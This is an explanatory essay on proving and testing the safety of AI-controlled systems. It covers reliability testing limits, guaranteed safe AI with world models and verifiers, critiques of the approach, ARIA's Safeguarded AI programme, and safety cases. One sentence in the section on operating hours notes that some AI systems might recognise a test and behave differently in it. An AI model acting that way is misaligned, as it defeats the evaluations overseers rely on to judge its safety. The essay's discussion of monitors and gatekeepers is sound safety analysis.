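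Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examines possible ways to shorten reliability testing. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission at ten inputs a second. The 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running time to appear. Another is to test faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, this works for a system that makes one decision a day, because the expected test time is only 1.3 years. But a flight computer makes ten or more decisions a second, so the same tests would run no faster than real time.

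Cheap computing has weakened the objection that testing would take too long, since a hundred thousand simulators running at ten times real-time speed would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. The conclusion still holds, because a simulator is a system model, and those hours support the claim that the car is safe only if the simulator is adequate.

Evidence from real operating hours has a similar weakness when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver intervening. One might conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The record supports only "probably", because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of achieving it. They add that the inference may fail if human drivers get used to automated cars and become more aggressive around them. Some AI systems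 might also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

Testing achieves more when it is combined with a well-founded proof. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes how engineers can start from their confidence that a system has no faults and use *conservative Bayesian inference* to estimate its long-run survival. In a simple version, suppose they are 99% sure that the model is adequate, and that an inadequate model would cause failures at some constant but unknown rate r per hour. The probability that the model is inadequate, the system survives T hours anyway and then fails in the next hour is about

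0.01·r·e^(−rT)

The risk added by doubt about the model is largest at r = 1/T, where it equals 0.0037/T, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already. After a million failure-free hours, this doubt therefore adds at most about 4 in a billion to the risk in the next hour. The million hours alone would support only a bound of 3 in a million.

A proof and a service record together can therefore come near the aviation target, though neither could alone. But the calculation is sound only if there is a good reason for the initial 99% and the failure rate doesn't rise later, as it would with worn pads. People must also be exposed to the system during its first million hours, when the chance of a failure could be close to 1%.

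### Harm that breaks no written rule

So far, "failure" has meant leaving the safe set. People can come to harm while the system stays inside it, which adds another quantity to the bound:

P(harm) ≤ P(rule broken | A) + P(not A) + P(harm with no rule broken)

Suppose a safety filter brakes a car hard on a motorway and stops it a metre short of an obstacle. A lorry then hits the car from behind, even though the barrier function never drops below zero. The proof is correct and the braking model is accurate, but the designers defined the safe set without accounting for the lorry.

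The size of this gap depends on the task. Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing safety specifications as routine in automatic control, where "do not collide" has a clear meaning. A rule against a chatbot giving harmful advice is far harder to formalise, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers often substitute something measurable, which can fail under optimisation in the same way as the learned cost models described earlier.

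It is easier to prove that a system obeys a narrow rule. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This guarantee requires a list of those pathogens and a way of recognising them, and a pathogen missing from the list belongs to the last term of the inequality. Broader rules catch more hazards but block more harmless uses, and proof cannot establish that the list of hazards is complete.

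### The case for guarantees relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless argue that the most safety-critical AI systems should have quantitative guarantees of this kind. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, combines a safety specification and a verifier with a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that holds relative to the world model. CBF filters and shields are small examples of this approach.

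Part of their argument is historical. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, but bridge builders also learned from the collapses and had materials they could test, so it does not show how well a proof works before there have been any accidents.

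The proposal has several ways of dealing with a wrong model. One is to make the model conservative, so that it includes everything that might happen and some things that never will. Nobody can predict exactly how people will behave, so the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check safety for all of them, as a shield does for the moves of its imaginary opponent. The model then has to be wide enough rather than accurate. As with the robust shields and uncertainty sets described earlier, a very wide model may leave no useful action.

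Another safeguard is to monitor the system in use. If observations stop matching the world model, a trusted backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose guarantees for limited periods, after which the system must pass verification again or stop. The model can become wrong at any step, so a shorter period reduces the risk from errors that arise during operation, such as when a road ices over. It helps much less if the model was wrong from the start. If there is a 1% chance that the brakes never matched their specification, that chance is the same for a ten-minute guarantee as for a ten-hour one.

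### Objections and replies

One critic of the proposal is Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why.

Supporters reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a reason to prefer formal models, since engineers can test an explicit assumption, such as a braking figure. But writing an assumption down does not make it more likely to be true, so the reply doesn't settle how much doubt about the model remains.

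Hatfield-Dodds also objects that no verification tool can usefully analyse a model with billions of parameters. This objection barely applies to the filters in earlier sections, which check each proposed action without analysing the policy that produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise leave open how the AI system was built, provided that the verifier checks its output.

The dispute over biology is harder to settle. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesisers should prove their products safe for humans, which he considers wildly beyond present science. Supporters answer that this does not require simulating a whole body. A conservative model could check only whether any protein from a virus can get it into a human cell, and reject every sequence for which this cannot be clearly ruled out. This problem is much smaller but still very hard,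 and the check would also block some useful gene therapies. It is sound only if entering cells in this way is the only route to harm, so it would wrongly pass a sequence that codes for a toxin.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This does not quite follow. A planner needs to predict only the results of its chosen plan, which it may have chosen because they are easy to predict, whereas a safety model has to cover every action the system might take. The planner's knowledge may also be in a form that no human can inspect.

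The guarantee is conditional and run-time monitoring checks the condition, so the objection that a real guarantee would need no monitoring misreads the proposal. The monitor may still fail to detect a problem in time. If a car's brakes are 10% weak at every level of braking, gentle braking reveals the fault long before an emergency, but if they weaken only when hot, the first evidence may come during the emergency stop itself.

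Critics also ask how anyone can know that a proof applies to a particular machine. Cryptographic signatures can show that the software is the verified version, but checking that the brake pads match the model requires regular inspection.

Hatfield-Dodds agrees with Dalrymple and colleagues more than the titles of their work suggest, since both want formal verification to be one part of a portfolio of methods. They disagree mainly about how far verification can be applied beyond software and well-understood machines, and the experiments so far have not tested that.

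### A British programme changes course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt described here to put the proposal into practice. It set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify its output.

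In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities the team would have developed to arrive without ARIA's help. The programme instead expanded its work on tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

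ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme dropped a planned funding call for *cyber-physical* applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. Existing projects continue. On its web page, the programme cites rapid progress in AI, which it says disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

Nora Ammann, who has since become director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that the £18 million intended for machine learning went to the tools. She adds that the plan also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient to attack.

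None of these reasons is a finding about whether world models are accurate enough, so the change doesn't prove either side of the debate right. The choice of cybersecurity does fit the critics' view that proofs work best in closed domains, because the code being verified is most of the system. Ammann also cites an earlier success, HACMS, a US defence research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But ARIA chose the field for its urgency and faster feedback, and Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets.

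Ammann also observes that as AI systems take over the work of finding proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Easier proofs reduce the risks that proofs can cover, but people must still judge the risk that the specs or assumptions are wrong. One track of the programme's 2026 funding call funds adversarial evaluation, which can expose some false assumptions.

### What assurance practice adds

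Engineers in safety-critical industries rarely rely on a proof alone. They bring their evidence together in a *safety case*, or assurance case, which *Safe AI* (2022) describes as a structured argument linking safety claims to evidence. For the car, one claim might be that the brakes deliver at least 7.2 m/s², supported by brake tests and maintenance records. *Assurance 2.0* recommends recording each reason for doubt, such as a lack of tests on hot brakes, as a *defeater*, which the engineers must then remove or reduce.

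A safety case is therefore a good place to examine doubts about the system model, but it cannot establish a reliable, very small probability that the model is wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses two ways to calculate overall confidence. One subtracts the doubts about all the claims from 100%, and the other multiplies together the confidence in each claim. With 20 claims at 99% each, the results are 80% and 82%. Adding another uncertain claim lowers both figures, even if it makes the case more thorough. The second method also assumes that the claims are independent, which they seldom are.

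Standards in several industries demand stricter evidence for more dangerous functions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles. For autonomous systems, Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, stresses the need to keep checking assumptions after deployment. She warns that simulators, monitors and safety cases may encode different assumptions. If a car's filter needs 7.2 m/s² of braking but its monitor raises an alarm only below 7.0, the proof does not cover a car that can brake at only 7.1, and the monitor gives no warning.

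The usual additions to a filter help in different ways, and each can share an assumption with it.

| Addition | How it helps | What it may share with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | keep the system out of conditions the model does not cover | the sensors that detect rain or fog |
| Assumption monitor | detects a wrong model during use | the sensors, and the predictions it compares them with |
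| Backup controller | prevents harm when the model is wrong | the brakes, power supply or map |
| Human authority | lets a person overrule a wrong command | the readings on the display |
| Incident reporting | corrects the model after a failure | the designers' idea of what counts as an incident |
| Safety case | exposes untested assumptions | the list of hazards |

A backup is the only addition here for which theory offers a simple way to multiply small numbers. Two ordinary channels do not justify multiplying their failure rates, because a situation that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at the rates that matter. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a different arrangement. One channel is complex,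 and the other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails. Either can bring the system to a safe state. The probability of a system failure when the protection is needed is then at most

P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is not perfect)

If the complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. The two probabilities can be multiplied because a perfect channel never fails, however hard the situation.

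In practice, nobody knows either number exactly, and doubts about the two may be linked. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, develop cautious ways to reason about such systems. For example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers have misunderstood the hazard. In that case, the complex channel fails once in 100 demands and the simple one is imperfect. Otherwise, the complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands and the simple one is perfect. Multiplying the averages gives a bound of about 2 failures per million demands, but the correct bound is 100.

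A safety filter can serve as the simple channel behind a learned policy only if it meets the theorem's conditions. A filter that sometimes causes a crash, like the conventional one on the simulated race track, does not meet them. Even a simple emergency brake is not perfect if it assumes the car can decelerate at 8 m/s² and worn pads prevent that. A backup with its own brakes would be more useful than a second program commanding the same brakes.

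Human authority helps when people have time to act and a source of information the fault has not affected. The Lufthansa crew had several minutes and a technician on the ground who could compare all three sensors, whereas the passengers of a car 25 m from an obstacle have about a second to act.

Incident reports are one of the few remedies for an incomplete specification because they can help engineers correct hazards that nobody foresaw. They usually arrive after the harm, so they are least useful where even one failure is unacceptable. Reports of near misses are more useful there. If operators report every time a filter had no permitted action or braking was weaker than modelled, engineers may find the wrong assumption before it causes a death.
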